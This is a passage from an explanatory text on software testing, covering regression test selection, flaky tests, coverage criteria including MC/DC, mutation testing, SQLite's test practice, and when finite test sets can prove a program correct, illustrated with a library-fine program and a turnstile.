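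Descriptive names seem the most promising, because they let the reviewer compare the output with a description that did not come from the program. An explicit check alongside the snapshot does the same, and the update command does not overwrite it. Only 20 of the 380 tests that Cruz read combined a snapshot with an explicit check.

### Rerunning only the affected tests

When a suite is too large to rerun in full after every change, developers can use regression test selection to run only the tests that the change might affect. A selection method is safe if it never skips a test that could reveal a fault in the new version. Rothermel and Harrold described one such method in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997) and proved that it is safe under certain conditions. It compares the possible paths through the old and new versions of a program and selects the tests that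 run the changed code.

Safe selection is possible because a change to a program's code is local. If a test runs none of the changed code and everything else stays the same, the computer carries out exactly the same instructions as before and gets the same result. Suppose the library's software has three tests:

| Test | Functions that the test runs |
|---|---|
| Fine for an 18-year-old | `fine`, `is_adult` |
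| Overdue letter to a reader | `letter`, `fine`, `is_adult` |
| Catalogue search | `search` |

Suppose a programmer corrects `is_adult`, the function that checks the reader's age. The fine test has to run again because the fine depends on the age check. The letter never mentions the reader's age, but it states the fine, so the letter test has to run again too. The search test runs none of this code, so its last result is still valid and the tool can skip it.

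A selection tool chooses tests this way after every change. It compares the new code with the old, uses its record of dependencies to pick the tests, runs them, and updates the record. Many tools record which files or classes a test depends on instead of which functions. *Efficient Incremental Code Coverage Analysis for Regression Test Suites* (2024) explains that this requires little computation but selects some tests unnecessarily. If `search` and `is_adult` were in the same file, such a tool would also rerun the search test, which would be safe but unnecessary.

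The time that test selection saves depends on the language and the tool. In Python, loading one file often loads many others, so a tool that tracks files finds that nearly every test depends on nearly everything. It is also hard to tell before the program runs which function a name refers to. Because of this, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2026), in *Names Are All You Need*, first assume that a name could refer to any function or other piece of code with that name. Their tool starts from the names in a test, finds all the code they might refer to, collects the names in that code, and continues until it finds nothing new. It then discards connections that earlier runs and the surrounding code make implausible.

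Wang and colleagues tried the tool on 500 past changes to ten open-source projects. They recorded which tests ran the changed code to find out which ones each change really affected. The tool skipped 70% of the test files on average and cut total testing time by 46%. A safe method that tracked whole files skipped only about 7%. The new tool missed at least one affected test in two of the 500 changes, so it was not perfectly safe, but the best earlier tool for Python missed at least one in 117.

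The reduction in testing can be much larger. In *Addressing the Regression Test Problem with Change Impact Analysis for Ada*, Jones (2016) reports 97% fewer test executions with a method meant for software whose failures have very serious consequences. That figure comes from a single program, a server that looks up internet addresses.

The condition that everything else stays the same is easy to overlook. The database change behind the Cloudflare outage left the affected query's code untouched, so a selection tool that compares versions of the program's code would not have selected the query's tests in response. The argument also fails for changes that are not local, such as retraining a language model, which can alter its answer to any question.

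Some companies cannot track dependencies because their systems combine several programming languages and communicate over networks, but they can train a model to predict which tests a change is likely to break. Such models usually learn from past failures. In *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*, Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026) instead trained theirs on which tests and code developers had tended to change together. On three large projects, including one at BMW, it ranked tests nearly as well as models trained on failures. Prediction can save a lot of time, but it gives no guarantee about the tests it leaves out, so a pass covers only the tests that ran. A pass after a safe selection covers the whole suite, because the skipped tests would have given the same results as before.

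### Tests that fail for no apparent reason

All of this assumes that a test gives the same result whenever it runs on the same code. Ziftci and Cavalcanti, in *De-Flake Your Tests*, a paper from Google, call this one of the key assumptions about regression tests. A flaky test violates it by sometimes passing and sometimes failing although nothing under test has changed. (Language models often vary their answers in the same way.)

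Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, lists causes of flaky tests, including concurrent operations finishing in a different order, unreliable third-party code, and problems with the computers that run the tests. One of Google's Chromium browser tests, which printed a very large image, timed out after 31 seconds, then passed in 15 seconds when the system reran it. Google later analyzed its own tests and found that larger ones are more likely to be flaky.

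Micco reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result, and almost 16% of the tests were flaky to some degree. Of the changes from passing to failing, 84% involved a flaky test. A typical project had about 1,000 tests, all of which had to pass before a release, so on average about 15 would fail for reasons unrelated to the code. Google's later analysis found that about 63,000 tests, less than 2% of the total, had a flaky run in a given week. This is compatible with the 16% figure because many tests flake only occasionally.

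Jungwirth and colleagues examined 1,065 test failures over 50 months in JabRef, a reference manager, and found that more than 90% were flaky. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) examined 52,610 cases in which developers of open-source Java projects reran their automatic checks. In 68% of them, the outcome changed although the code had not. Developers tend to rerun failures they already doubt, so this rate does not apply to automatic checks in general.

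Flaky tests also take up computing time and developers' time. The software company SAP spends 500 hours of computing time a day rerunning them for one of its products, according to Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026) in *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* In one industrial setting, developers spent at least 2.5% of their productive time on flaky tests, according to earlier research cited in *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026).

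### What rerunning does to a pass

The usual response to a suspicious failure is to run the test again. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chromium's system automatically reruns a failing test up to five times. If any attempt succeeds, the system labels the test flaky and lets the new version through. A pass then means that each test succeeded at least once within six attempts.

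This rule works well against a fault that always produces the wrong output. The library's faulty program charges an 18-year-old nothing every time, so a test with the right fine fails on all six attempts. But some faults appear only now and then. If a new fault makes a test fail on a fraction q of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of six succeeds is

1 − q⁶.

A fault that causes a failure half the time gets through in 98% of cases, and even one that causes a failure nine times out of ten gets through in 47%. Such faults can affect users as well as tests. The Chromium developers traced the flaky printing test to a request for so much memory that it sometimes crashed the process that draws graphics.

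Ignoring flaky tests altogether would be worse. Haben and colleagues studied 10,000 consecutive rounds of Chromium testing and found that tests which flaked at some other time had revealed more than a third of all regression faults. They counted a fault only if a test failed on every attempt, so the figure leaves out intermittent faults. They also evaluated software that predicts which tests are flaky. It was right 99% of the time when it labeled a test flaky, yet a team that dismissed every failure it flagged would have missed 76% of the regression faults. Micco describes the same danger when people judge the failures themselves, because they learn to ignore alarms that are usually false and sometimes dismiss a real failure.

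A tester also cannot easily prove that a test is reliable. If a test fails at random with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) applies this formula to a test that fails once in 10,000 runs, and finds that a thousand reruns have less than a 10% chance of exposing it. Gültekin and colleagues cite a study that ran the suites of 24 projects 10,000 times each and still did not find every flaky test.

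Teams benefit from keeping the result of every attempt, not only the last. A test that used to fail once in a thousand runs and now fails once in ten has probably detected something, even if it passes on the second try. Google has a tool that monitors test results for such shifts and tries to identify the change that caused them. Anyone who relies on a pass should therefore ask how many attempts it took and whether the team excluded any tests for being flaky.

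## Measuring how thoroughly a suite tests a program

A suite can pass on the first attempt, with no flaky tests and no tests left out, because it hardly tests the program. Testers therefore measure the suite too. The most common measure is coverage, the share of the program's code that runs during the tests. A more demanding measure is the mutation score, the share of small, planted faults that the tests detect.

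### Statements, branches and paths

The library's program is six lines long. The word `return` ends the run and gives the answer, so the run ends at line 2 for anyone under 18.

```
1  if age < 18:
2      return 0
3  amount = 0.20 * days
4  if amount > 10:
5      amount = 10
6  return amount
```

Suppose the suite consists of three tests:

| Test | Age | Days late | Expected fine | Lines that run |
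|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 10 | 5 | $0.00 | 1, 2 |
| Short delay | 40 | 5 | $1.00 | 1, 3, 4, 6 |
| Long delay | 40 | 100 | $10.00 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

Statement coverage is the share of statements that run at least once. Together, the child and long-delay tests run all six lines, so those two alone reach 100%. But a program that charged every adult $10, however short the delay, would also pass both tests.

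Branch coverage is stricter because it counts the outcomes of each decision. The program makes two decisions with two outcomes each, and the same two tests produce only three of the four outcomes because neither test involves an adult whose fine stays below the maximum. The short-delay test adds that outcome and brings branch coverage to 100%.

Path coverage measures how many of the complete routes through a program the tests take. This program has three routes, and the three tests take them all. But twenty independent two-way decisions in a row create 2²⁰ routes, more than a million, and a loop can add a route for each possible number of repetitions. Full path coverage is therefore rarely practical for larger programs.

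Now suppose the programmer writes `age <= 18` ("18 or under") in line 1. The three tests run the same lines as before and give the same fines. They cover every statement, branch and path, but the program still gives 365 wrong answers. Only a test at exactly 18 can reveal the mistake, and none of these criteria requires one, because ages 10 and 40 already produce both outcomes of the decision.

### The aviation criterion

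Some aircraft software has to meet a stricter standard called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain it in the NASA publication *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. DO-178B, the aviation standard of the time, required MC/DC only for the most critical software. The next level down needed only branch coverage, and the level below that needed only statement coverage.

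MC/DC matters when one decision depends on several conditions. Suppose the library also exempts its own staff, so that line 1 becomes `if age < 18 or staff`. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Three tests do so:

| Test | Under 18? | Staff? | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in age and have different outcomes, so age affects the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in staff membership, and their outcomes also differ. Tests 1 and 3 alone would achieve branch coverage, but they cannot reveal that a programmer forgot about staff. Testing a child on the staff and an adult who isn't would give each condition both values and produce both outcomes. But a program with "and" in place of "or" would also pass those two tests, and test 1 would catch that mistake.

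A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of about 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five airborne systems, about four-fifths had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Trying every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

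A suite can satisfy MC/DC and still miss the mistake about 18-year-olds. The three tests do so if the child in test 1 is 10 and the adults in the other two are 40.

### What coverage leaves out

Coverage records which code the tests ran, whether or not they checked the result. If the library's programmer deleted the expected fines from all three tests, a coverage tool would still report 100%.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* shows how large this gap can be when language models write both the program and the tests. The researchers collected 6,066 faults in programs that five models wrote. They assembled small suites from a large pool of model-written tests, so that each suite covered as much code as the whole pool. They counted a fault as triggered if a test made the faulty program's output differ from a correct program's, and as detected only if the test also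 failed.

Suites built for statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, and suites built for branch coverage triggered 38.9%, but both kinds detected only 1% to 2%. Most tests that produced a wrong answer still passed, because their expected output was wrong too. The study concentrated on difficult faults, so the figures would be higher for ordinary ones, but this does not explain why so many tests passed despite producing wrong answers.

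Coverage also cannot reveal code that nobody wrote. Suppose the library's rules waive the fine for days when it is closed, but the programmer overlooked this. The program has no line about closing days, so the coverage report has no such line to mark as unexecuted. Hayhurst and colleagues make the same point about tests that programmers derive from the code. DO-178B therefore required testers to write tests from the requirements first and measure coverage afterwards. If some code never ran, either a test was missing or the program did something nobody had asked for.

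### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether a suite notices when the program changes. A tool makes a copy of the program with one small alteration, called a mutant, and runs the suite on it. If any test gives a different result, the suite has killed the mutant. Otherwise the mutant survives. Here are six mutants of the original library program, with the results of the three tests:

| Line | Original | Mutant | Result |
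|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `age < 18` | `age > 18` | Killed: the child pays $1.00 |
| 1 | `age < 18` | `age <= 18` | Survives |
| 3 | `0.20 * days` | `0.20 + days` | Killed: five days cost $5.20 |
| 4 | `amount > 10` | `amount < 10` | Killed: five days cost $10.00 |
| 4 | `amount > 10` | `amount >= 10` | Survives |
| 5 | `amount = 10` | `amount = 11` | Killed: 100 days cost $11.00 |

The surviving mutant in line 1 is a common mistake, and it shows the tester which test is missing. A test with an 18-year-old who is ten days late kills the mutant.

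No test can kill the surviving mutant in line 4, because it runs differently from the original only when the amount is exactly $10, and then it replaces $10 with $10. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the mutation score, which *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) defines as the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent ones. The three tests score 4 out of 5, or 80%, and adding the test at age 18 raises the score to 100%.

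Equivalent mutants make the method laborious. *Learning from Mutants* (2026) notes that mutant equivalence is undecidable in general, so no procedure can give the right answer for every program. Somebody has to look at the surviving mutants, and a large project can have thousands of them.

The method also rests on two assumptions, which *Teralizer* (2025) sets out. The competent programmer hypothesis is that real faults are often small deviations from a correct program. The coupling effect is that tests which detect simple faults will generally also detect more complex ones. The slip about 18-year-olds fits the first assumption well, but the forgotten rule about closing days does not, because no small change to the six lines would create or remove that fault. In *Coverage and Its Discontents*, Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) called the evidence for both assumptions "interesting but not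 completely compelling".

These assumptions may be even less reliable for faults made by language models. In the study of 6,066 faults, suites built to kill mutants triggered 32.2% of them, slightly fewer than suites built for statement coverage. The researchers suggest that models make different kinds of mistakes from people. They also chose the hardest faults, which may have put mutation testing at a disadvantage because mutants are meant to imitate simple ones.

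A high mutation score does not show that the expected outputs are right. Suppose the library's program had the slip from the start, and the suite includes a golden output of $0 for the 18-year-old. One of the tool's mutants then replaces `age <= 18` with `age < 18`, which makes it the correct program, and the suite kills it. Because a suite can score 100% and still reject the repair, the score is evidence of how well the suite supports the no-change claim, but it is not evidence for the tested-case claim.

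### The dispute over coverage and detected faults

It takes experiments to find out whether test suites with more coverage detect more faults, and two papers at the same 2014 conference seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java projects with between 80,000 and 724,000 lines of code. From each project's own tests, they drew 1,000 random suites at each of several sizes (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on, up to 3,000 where the project had enough), for a total of 31,000 suites. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed. To avoid inspecting surviving mutants by hand, they treated any mutant that a project's full suite missed as equivalent to the original program. This removed 35% of the mutants in one project, and some of those probably reflected real gaps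 in the tests.

They compared the two measures using Kendall's τ, which is calculated over every pair of suites. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of pairs in which the suite with more coverage also killed more mutants, minus the share in which it killed fewer. A τ of 0.94 means that the two measures rank 97% of pairs the same way, and a τ of 0 means that coverage predicts which suite kills more mutants no better than a coin toss.

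When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the size of the suites, the correlation τ was between 0.79 and 0.95. But a bigger suite tends to run more code and kill more mutants, whatever its quality. When they compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell, usually to a low or moderate level. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. For Joda Time, which handles dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. Branch coverage and a criterion close to MC/DC predicted no better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding neglected code but is a poor target, and that the MC/DC requirement might add expense without improving quality.

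Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, compared whole projects. They started with 1,254 Java projects from GitHub, of which only 729 had tests, and got usable statement coverage results for 232. Coverage predicted the share of killed mutants well, with a τ of 0.82, or 0.54 for tool-generated suites. They reported that coverage explained 94% of the variation, but they had forced the fitted line through zero, which usually inflates that figure. Suite size added little to the prediction once they accounted for statement coverage.

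These results conflict less than the titles suggest. Some projects have hardly any tests and others test almost everything, and coverage easily distinguishes them. Two random samples of 100 tests from the same suite are much more alike, so coverage has less variation to predict.

Inozemtseva and Holmes had also used a normalized score, which divides the number of mutants a suite kills by the number in the code it runs. On the web page for his paper, *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, Gopinath also objected that this divisor depends directly on statement coverage, and argued that the score's correlation with coverage was therefore weak by construction. This overstates the effect of the division, because the normalized score still had a τ of 0.50 to 0.84 with coverage in four of the five projects before they controlled for size. Controlling for size also lowered the correlation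 between coverage and the ordinary score.

A more serious weakness of both studies is that they counted mutants instead of real faults. Groce and colleagues, two of whom had worked on Gopinath's paper, warned that this may make coverage look like a better measure than it is. Tools spread mutants evenly through a program, and a test cannot kill a mutant in a line it never runs, so kills are almost bound to rise with statement coverage. Real faults may be distributed quite differently.

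Gopinath and Holmes later worked together on a reanalysis (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* argues that researchers should not have held the size of the suite fixed. Programmers write tests for whatever they have not yet tested, rather than to reach a set number, and the suite grows as a result. If aiming for coverage leads to more tests, and more tests detect more faults, then comparing only suites of equal size removes part of the benefit of coverage. The number of tests is also a somewhat arbitrary unit, since a programmer can merge ten tests into one.

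Chen and colleagues also found a statistical problem in studies that ask whether a suite detects one particular real fault. In one of their examples, 23 of the 6,068 tests in a pool detect the fault. A random tenth of the pool will include at least one of the 23 about 91% of the time, since 1 − 0.9²³ ≈ 0.91. With so many suites detecting the fault, there is little variation to explain, and even a perfect relationship could produce a correlation of only about 0.56, which a reader would take for a moderate one. They use this to challenge a 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues, which found at most a weak link between mutation scores and real faults among suites of equal size.

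In their own experiment, Chen and colleagues used 231 real faults from Java projects. They picked tests at random, keeping each one that ran new code, until no remaining test could add coverage. They repeated this 100 times for each fault, and the resulting suites were more likely to detect the fault than random suites of the same size. Until coverage was exhausted, it guided test selection at least as well as mutants did. The best strategy was to exhaust coverage first and then choose tests that killed the surviving mutants. Google uses a similar approach.

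This experiment is closer to the choice programmers actually face, which is what to test next, and coverage guides that choice well. The experiment gives much less support for using coverage to grade a finished suite. When Chen and colleagues cut suites down while preserving their full coverage, the smaller suites were substantially worse at detecting faults. When they preserved the mutation score instead, most of the smaller suites still detected the faults.

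Evidence from software in use is weaker. Kochhar and colleagues, cited by Fujita and colleagues, studied 100 open-source Java projects and found no significant correlation between a project's coverage and the number of bugs discovered after release. Popular projects may have both more tests and more users to report bugs, which could hide a real benefit of coverage.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the 2014 and 2018 analyses on tests written by language models. Eleven models wrote 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods, each of which had a version with a real bug and a corrected version. When the models saw the correct code and had to catch bugs in later versions, coverage and mutation scores helped to show which models wrote more effective suites, even among suites of equal size. When the models saw the buggy code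 and had to expose the bug already in it, coverage was not a reliable guide. A regression suite fits the first case only if the version it started from was correct.

### SQLite

SQLite is a database engine built into many other programs, and its developers have taken coverage about as far as anyone has. *How SQLite Is Tested* reports about 156,000 lines of code in the library and about 92 million in its tests, 590 times as many. One of the four main test systems achieves 100% branch coverage and 100% MC/DC of the core library, which excludes some extensions. This system has about 50,000 test cases and runs them with different settings, for a total of 2.4 million tests. Before a release, the developers run about 248 million tests.

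They have also put 1,184 markers in the code, many at boundary values, and the coverage check requires tests that make each marked condition both true and false. With a marker for `age == 18` in the library's program, the check would have required the missing test.

They also use mutation testing. A script changes each branch instruction in turn so that the program either always jumps or never jumps at that point, and at least one test should then fail. These changes are cruder than the ones in the table above. The library's three tests would kill every mutant of this kind without testing an 18-year-old, which is one reason to have the boundary markers too. The script also produces equivalent mutants. One of them breaks a shortcut for looking up table names, which makes SQLite slower but doesn't change its answers. The developers label such branches so that the script skips them.

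Another test system checks the answers themselves. It runs 7.2 million queries on SQLite and on other database engines, including PostgreSQL, MySQL, Microsoft SQL Server and Oracle, and uses the other engines as pseudo-oracles by verifying that their answers match SQLite's.

Fuzzers still found faults. Early fuzzers generated inputs blindly, and SQLite's developers think the technique was not effective until 2014, when Michal Zalewski released American Fuzzy Lop. It uses coverage to guide its search:

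1. Take an existing input and alter it slightly.
2. Run the program on the altered input and record which parts of the code run.
3. If the program does something new, such as taking a new path, keep the input and alter it further. Otherwise discard it.

By repeating these steps, the fuzzer can reach behavior the program's designers never imagined. In SQLite it mostly triggered assertions the developers had written into the program, but it also found a fair number of crashes and a few wrong results. Later the researcher Manuel Rigger built fuzzers specifically to find wrong answers, and he found many. Most were in obscure cases involving conversions between data types, and a good number were in features not yet released.

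SQLite's developers believe that full MC/DC had made SQLite more vulnerable to fuzzing. Careful programmers add defensive checks for situations that should never arise. If a situation can't arise, no test can take the branch that handles it, and the check keeps coverage below 100%. Pressure to reach 100% therefore discourages checks that would stop a strange input from doing harm. The developers now mark such checks so that the coverage tool ignores them.

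They have also shifted most of their testing time to fuzzing. Since 2018 they have run their own fuzzer, which alters the query and the database file together and tries about 500 million cases a day. Bug reports from outside fuzzers have almost stopped since then. The developers have added a few thousand of the most interesting inputs to the regression tests, and they do not consider any reported bug fixed until they have added tests that would expose it.

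They nevertheless call full coverage an extremely effective way to find and prevent bugs. They say that many new features and speed improvements would have been impossible without it, because it makes them confident that a change in one place has not broken something in another. It also lets them quickly fix what the fuzzers find, with little risk of new errors. They concede that the effort is "probably not cost effective for a typical application". The developers are judging their own work, with no comparison project, but their view fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that coverage is most useful for protecting behavior that is already right.

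Before each release, the developers also work through a checklist of about 200 items by hand. They have sometimes noticed a problem while running an item whose test passed, so they want a person to look at the output and ask, "Is this really right?"

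## When a finite set of tests can prove a program correct

The 248 million tests that SQLite's developers run before a release leave most possible queries untried, so Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence applies to them. People usually quote the remark by itself, but Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, derived it from an argument about a multiplication circuit that also helps to explain when a finite set of tests can prove a program correct.

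### Dijkstra's multiplier

Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit that multiplied two 27-digit binary integers. Each integer can take 2²⁷ values, so there are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, or about 18 million billion. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, and Dijkstra estimated that trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. In a lecture on the same theme, *On the reliability of programs*, he assumed 2¹⁴ multiplications a second and calculated 30,000 years.

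The circuit has to get every product right, even though it would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, because nobody knows in advance which ones they will be. Programmers also write "the product of x and y" without knowing the values of x and y, which is safe only if every product is right.

Testing a sample of inputs cannot establish that the circuit is correct, because the sample may miss whole classes of critical cases. If the circuit failed only when both numbers were at their maximum, a billion random tests would have about one chance in 18 million of finding the fault. Dijkstra concluded nobody can convincingly show that such a mechanism is correct by looking only at its inputs and outputs.

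Dijkstra argued that someone who understands how a mechanism works may be able to show that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". This reasoning covers most cases, so only the remaining ones need testing. For software, he saw no reason why the number of necessary tests could not eventually fall to zero. In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, he advised programmers to develop a program and its proof together, because proving a finished program correct would only add to their work.

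He wanted near-certainty about each component because large programs have so many of them. If a program has N components and each is right with probability p, the probability that the whole program is right is about pᴺ. A program with a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be right, has only about a 37% chance of being right.

Computers are now fast enough to test Dijkstra's example exhaustively. A processor that performed and checked a billion multiplications a second would get through all 2⁵⁴ cases in about 208 days, and a thousand such processors would need about five hours. But computers now routinely multiply 64-bit integers, which gives 2¹²⁸ possible cases. A million of these processors would take about 10¹⁶ years, several hundred thousand times the age of the universe. Adding one binary digit to both numbers quadruples the work, so faster hardware only makes it possible to test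 numbers a few digits longer.

### Testing every input

Many programs have few enough inputs to try them all. The library's program accepts 44,286 combinations of age and delay, and a computer can check its answer against the formula for every one in well under a second. If all the answers match, the program is correct for every reader aged 0 to 120 and every delay up to 365 days. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay on Dijkstra's remark, adds that correctness over a limited range is often enough. For example, a date function that works for every date within 10,000 years of today is good enough for most users.

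Exhaustive testing still requires an oracle for every input. If the oracle is the old version instead of the formula, a complete match proves only that the output has not changed. The output must also depend only on the listed inputs. If the program also read the current date, the 44,286 combinations would not cover every case.

A tester who has read the program can manage with far fewer tests. Suppose it is clear from the code that the program charges nothing below some whole-number age A, and otherwise charges r dollars a day up to a maximum of M dollars. Only the values of A, r and M are in doubt. Three tests settle them:

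| Age | Days late | Right fine |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 10 | $0.00 |
| 18 | 10 | $2.00 |
| 18 | 365 | $10.00 |

If a program of this form passes all three tests, it fines the 18-year-old but not the 17-year-old, so A is 18. The fine rises from $2 to $10 with a longer delay, so $2 is not the maximum, and a $2 fine for ten days makes r 20 cents. At that rate 365 days would cost $73, so $10 must be the maximum. The program is therefore right for all 44,286 inputs. The slip about 18-year-olds makes A equal to 19, and a program with that error fails the second test.

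A program that also waived the fine on day 200 would pass the same three tests. The tester can rule out that error only by reading the code.

### Polynomials

A similar argument works for polynomials, which are formulas such as x² + x that combine a variable and constants by addition and multiplication. The degree is the highest power of the variable. Two polynomials of degree at most d that agree on d + 1 different inputs agree on every input, so two tests are enough for a straight line and three for a quadratic.

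McBride, in *A polynomial testing principle*, traces his interest in this fact to a joke. While working as a teaching assistant in Edinburgh, he tried to show that a computer program for writing proofs could help first-year students, and used it to prove that

2 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + n) = n(n + 1).

The mathematicians who taught the students were unimpressed. McBride's mentor, Rod Burstall, asked whether the students couldn't just "bung in three numbers" and see that it worked. McBride replied that both sides of the equation are quadratic, so trying three numbers is a proof. Both sides equal 0, 2 and 6 for n = 0, 1 and 2.

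Three values are enough because the gaps between successive values of a quadratic always grow by the same amount. Here the gaps are 2 and 4, so the next gap must be 6 and the next value 12. Any two quadratics that start 0, 2, 6 therefore continue identically. Each additional degree requires taking gaps of gaps one more time before they become constant, which requires one more starting value. McBride turned this reasoning into a computer-checked proof of fewer than 400 lines.

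The proof fails without the limit on the degree. The formula n(n + 1) + n(n − 1)(n − 2) also gives 0, 2 and 6, but at n = 3 it gives 18 instead of 12. It has degree three, so three tests cannot exclude it.

### Machines with a limited number of states

Some programs respond differently to the same input depending on what has happened before. A finite-state machine is a model of such a program. It has a fixed number of internal states, and its response and next state depend only on its current state and the input. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use a turnstile as an example:

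| State | Input | Response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Coin | None | Unlocked |
| Locked | Push | Stays shut | Locked |
| Unlocked | Coin | None | Unlocked |
| Unlocked | Push | Opens | Locked |

A test is a sequence of inputs that starts with the turnstile locked. No finite suite can prove an arbitrary turnstile correct. If the longest test has 1,000 inputs, a faulty machine could behave properly for 1,000 inputs and go wrong on the next one. But a tester who knows the maximum number of states the machine can have is able to build a suite that catches every possible fault. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, showed how, as did M. P. Vasilevskii independently. Chow used the method to check designs, and it works equally well for checking a finished machine against its design:

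1. Count the states in the design (n) and set a limit on the number the machine might have (m).
2. List input sequences that reach every state and then try every input there. For the turnstile, these are the empty sequence, coin, push, coin–coin and coin–push.
3. Find inputs that distinguish every pair of states. Chow called this set W, which gives the W-method its name. For the turnstile, a single push is enough, because it opens only when unlocked.
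4. Follow each sequence from step 2 with each one from step 3. If m is larger than n, also insert every possible sequence of up to m − n inputs between them.
5. Run all the resulting tests from the starting state and compare the responses with the design.

If the turnstile can have at most two states, this produces five tests. Two of them are only the beginnings of longer ones, which leaves three:

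| Test | Right responses |
|---|---|
| Push, push | Stays shut, stays shut |
| Coin, coin, push | None, none, opens |
| Coin, push, push | None, opens, stays shut |

A machine that passes every test must be correct. It stays shut when pushed at the start and opens when pushed after a coin, so it has two different states, and by assumption it has no others. The last push in each test therefore shows which state the machine was in. It was still locked after a failed push, still unlocked after a second coin, and locked again after someone went through. These states and the machine's responses together confirm every row of the turnstile's design.

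Suppose a programmer adds a third state to the turnstile, so that a second coin lets a second person through. This machine passes all three tests, but the sequence coin, coin, push, push opens it twice when it should open once. If the tester raises the limit to three states, the W-method produces six tests, including this sequence.

For the turnstile, the suite has 3 × 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ tests, so each extra state doubles the number of tests. Ten extra states require 3,072 tests, and 30 require about 3.2 billion. The number grows faster with more kinds of input. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), it is at most proportional to n² × kᵉ⁺¹, where k is the number of different inputs and e is the number of extra states.

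Chow tried the method by hand on three real designs and allowed no extra states in any of them. A graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 tests, which revealed eight errors. A process control system with five states and four inputs needed 48 tests, which exposed a subtle error that a suite with full branch coverage could have missed. He did not finish checking the third design, which came from a telephone switching system.

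Vaandrager and Melse point out that a tester who cannot see inside a machine usually cannot justify a small limit on its number of states, because each additional yes-or-no variable can double that number. Five such variables could give the turnstile 64 states, and the suite would then need about 14 billion billion tests.

Vaandrager and Melse suggest limiting where the extra states are instead of how many there are. The tester assumes that every state is within a few inputs of the states that the design's sequences reach. They proved that W-method suites also catch every fault in this much larger class of machines. The six turnstile tests, for example, catch any faulty machine whose states are all at most one input away from the start or from the state after one coin. Such a machine can have up to five states, while the original W-method guarantee covered only machines with up to three.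 This assumption fits ordinary mistakes better, but a turnstile that jams after its thousandth coin still violates it.

### What an ideal test set requires

In all these examples, the tests prove correctness only together with an assumption that limits which programs are possible. The tests rule out every wrong program that the assumption allows. If it allows only finitely many programs, a finite set of tests is always enough, because for each wrong program the tester can include an input on which it differs from the right one. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves this and shows that the expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the number of programs.

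John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart looked for more general conditions in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975). They considered criteria for choosing tests, such as "run every statement at least once", and asked when passing a suite that meets the criterion proves a program correct. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, summarize the two conditions they proposed:

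- **Reliability:** if the program passes one suite that meets the criterion, it passes every suite that does.
- **Validity:** if the program has an error, at least one suite that meets the criterion reveals it.

If both conditions hold, passing a single suite that meets the criterion proves the program correct. A faulty program would fail at least one such suite because the criterion is valid, and it would then fail all of them because the criterion is reliable.

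For the library program with the slip, a criterion can satisfy one condition but not the other. "Run every statement" is valid because some suites that run every statement include an 18-year-old with a late book, but it is not reliable because other such suites leave that case out. "Test only readers over 30" is reliable because the faulty program passes every such suite, but it is not valid. Weyuker and Ostrand, whom Zhu and colleagues cite, objected that every criterion has at least one of these properties for any given program. If some suite that meets the criterion reveals the error, the criterion is valid, and if none does, it is reliable. To know whether a criterion has both properties, a tester would need to know what errors the program might contain.

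Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, proved that no procedure can find a reliable set of tests for every program. He called a set reliable if it reveals an error whenever the program has one, which combines Goodenough and Gerhart's two conditions. Every program has such a set. For a faulty program, a single input that produces a wrong answer is enough, and for a correct program any set will do. But if a procedure could always find the set, a computer could run those tests to determine whether any given program is correct, and computer scientists already knew that this was impossible.

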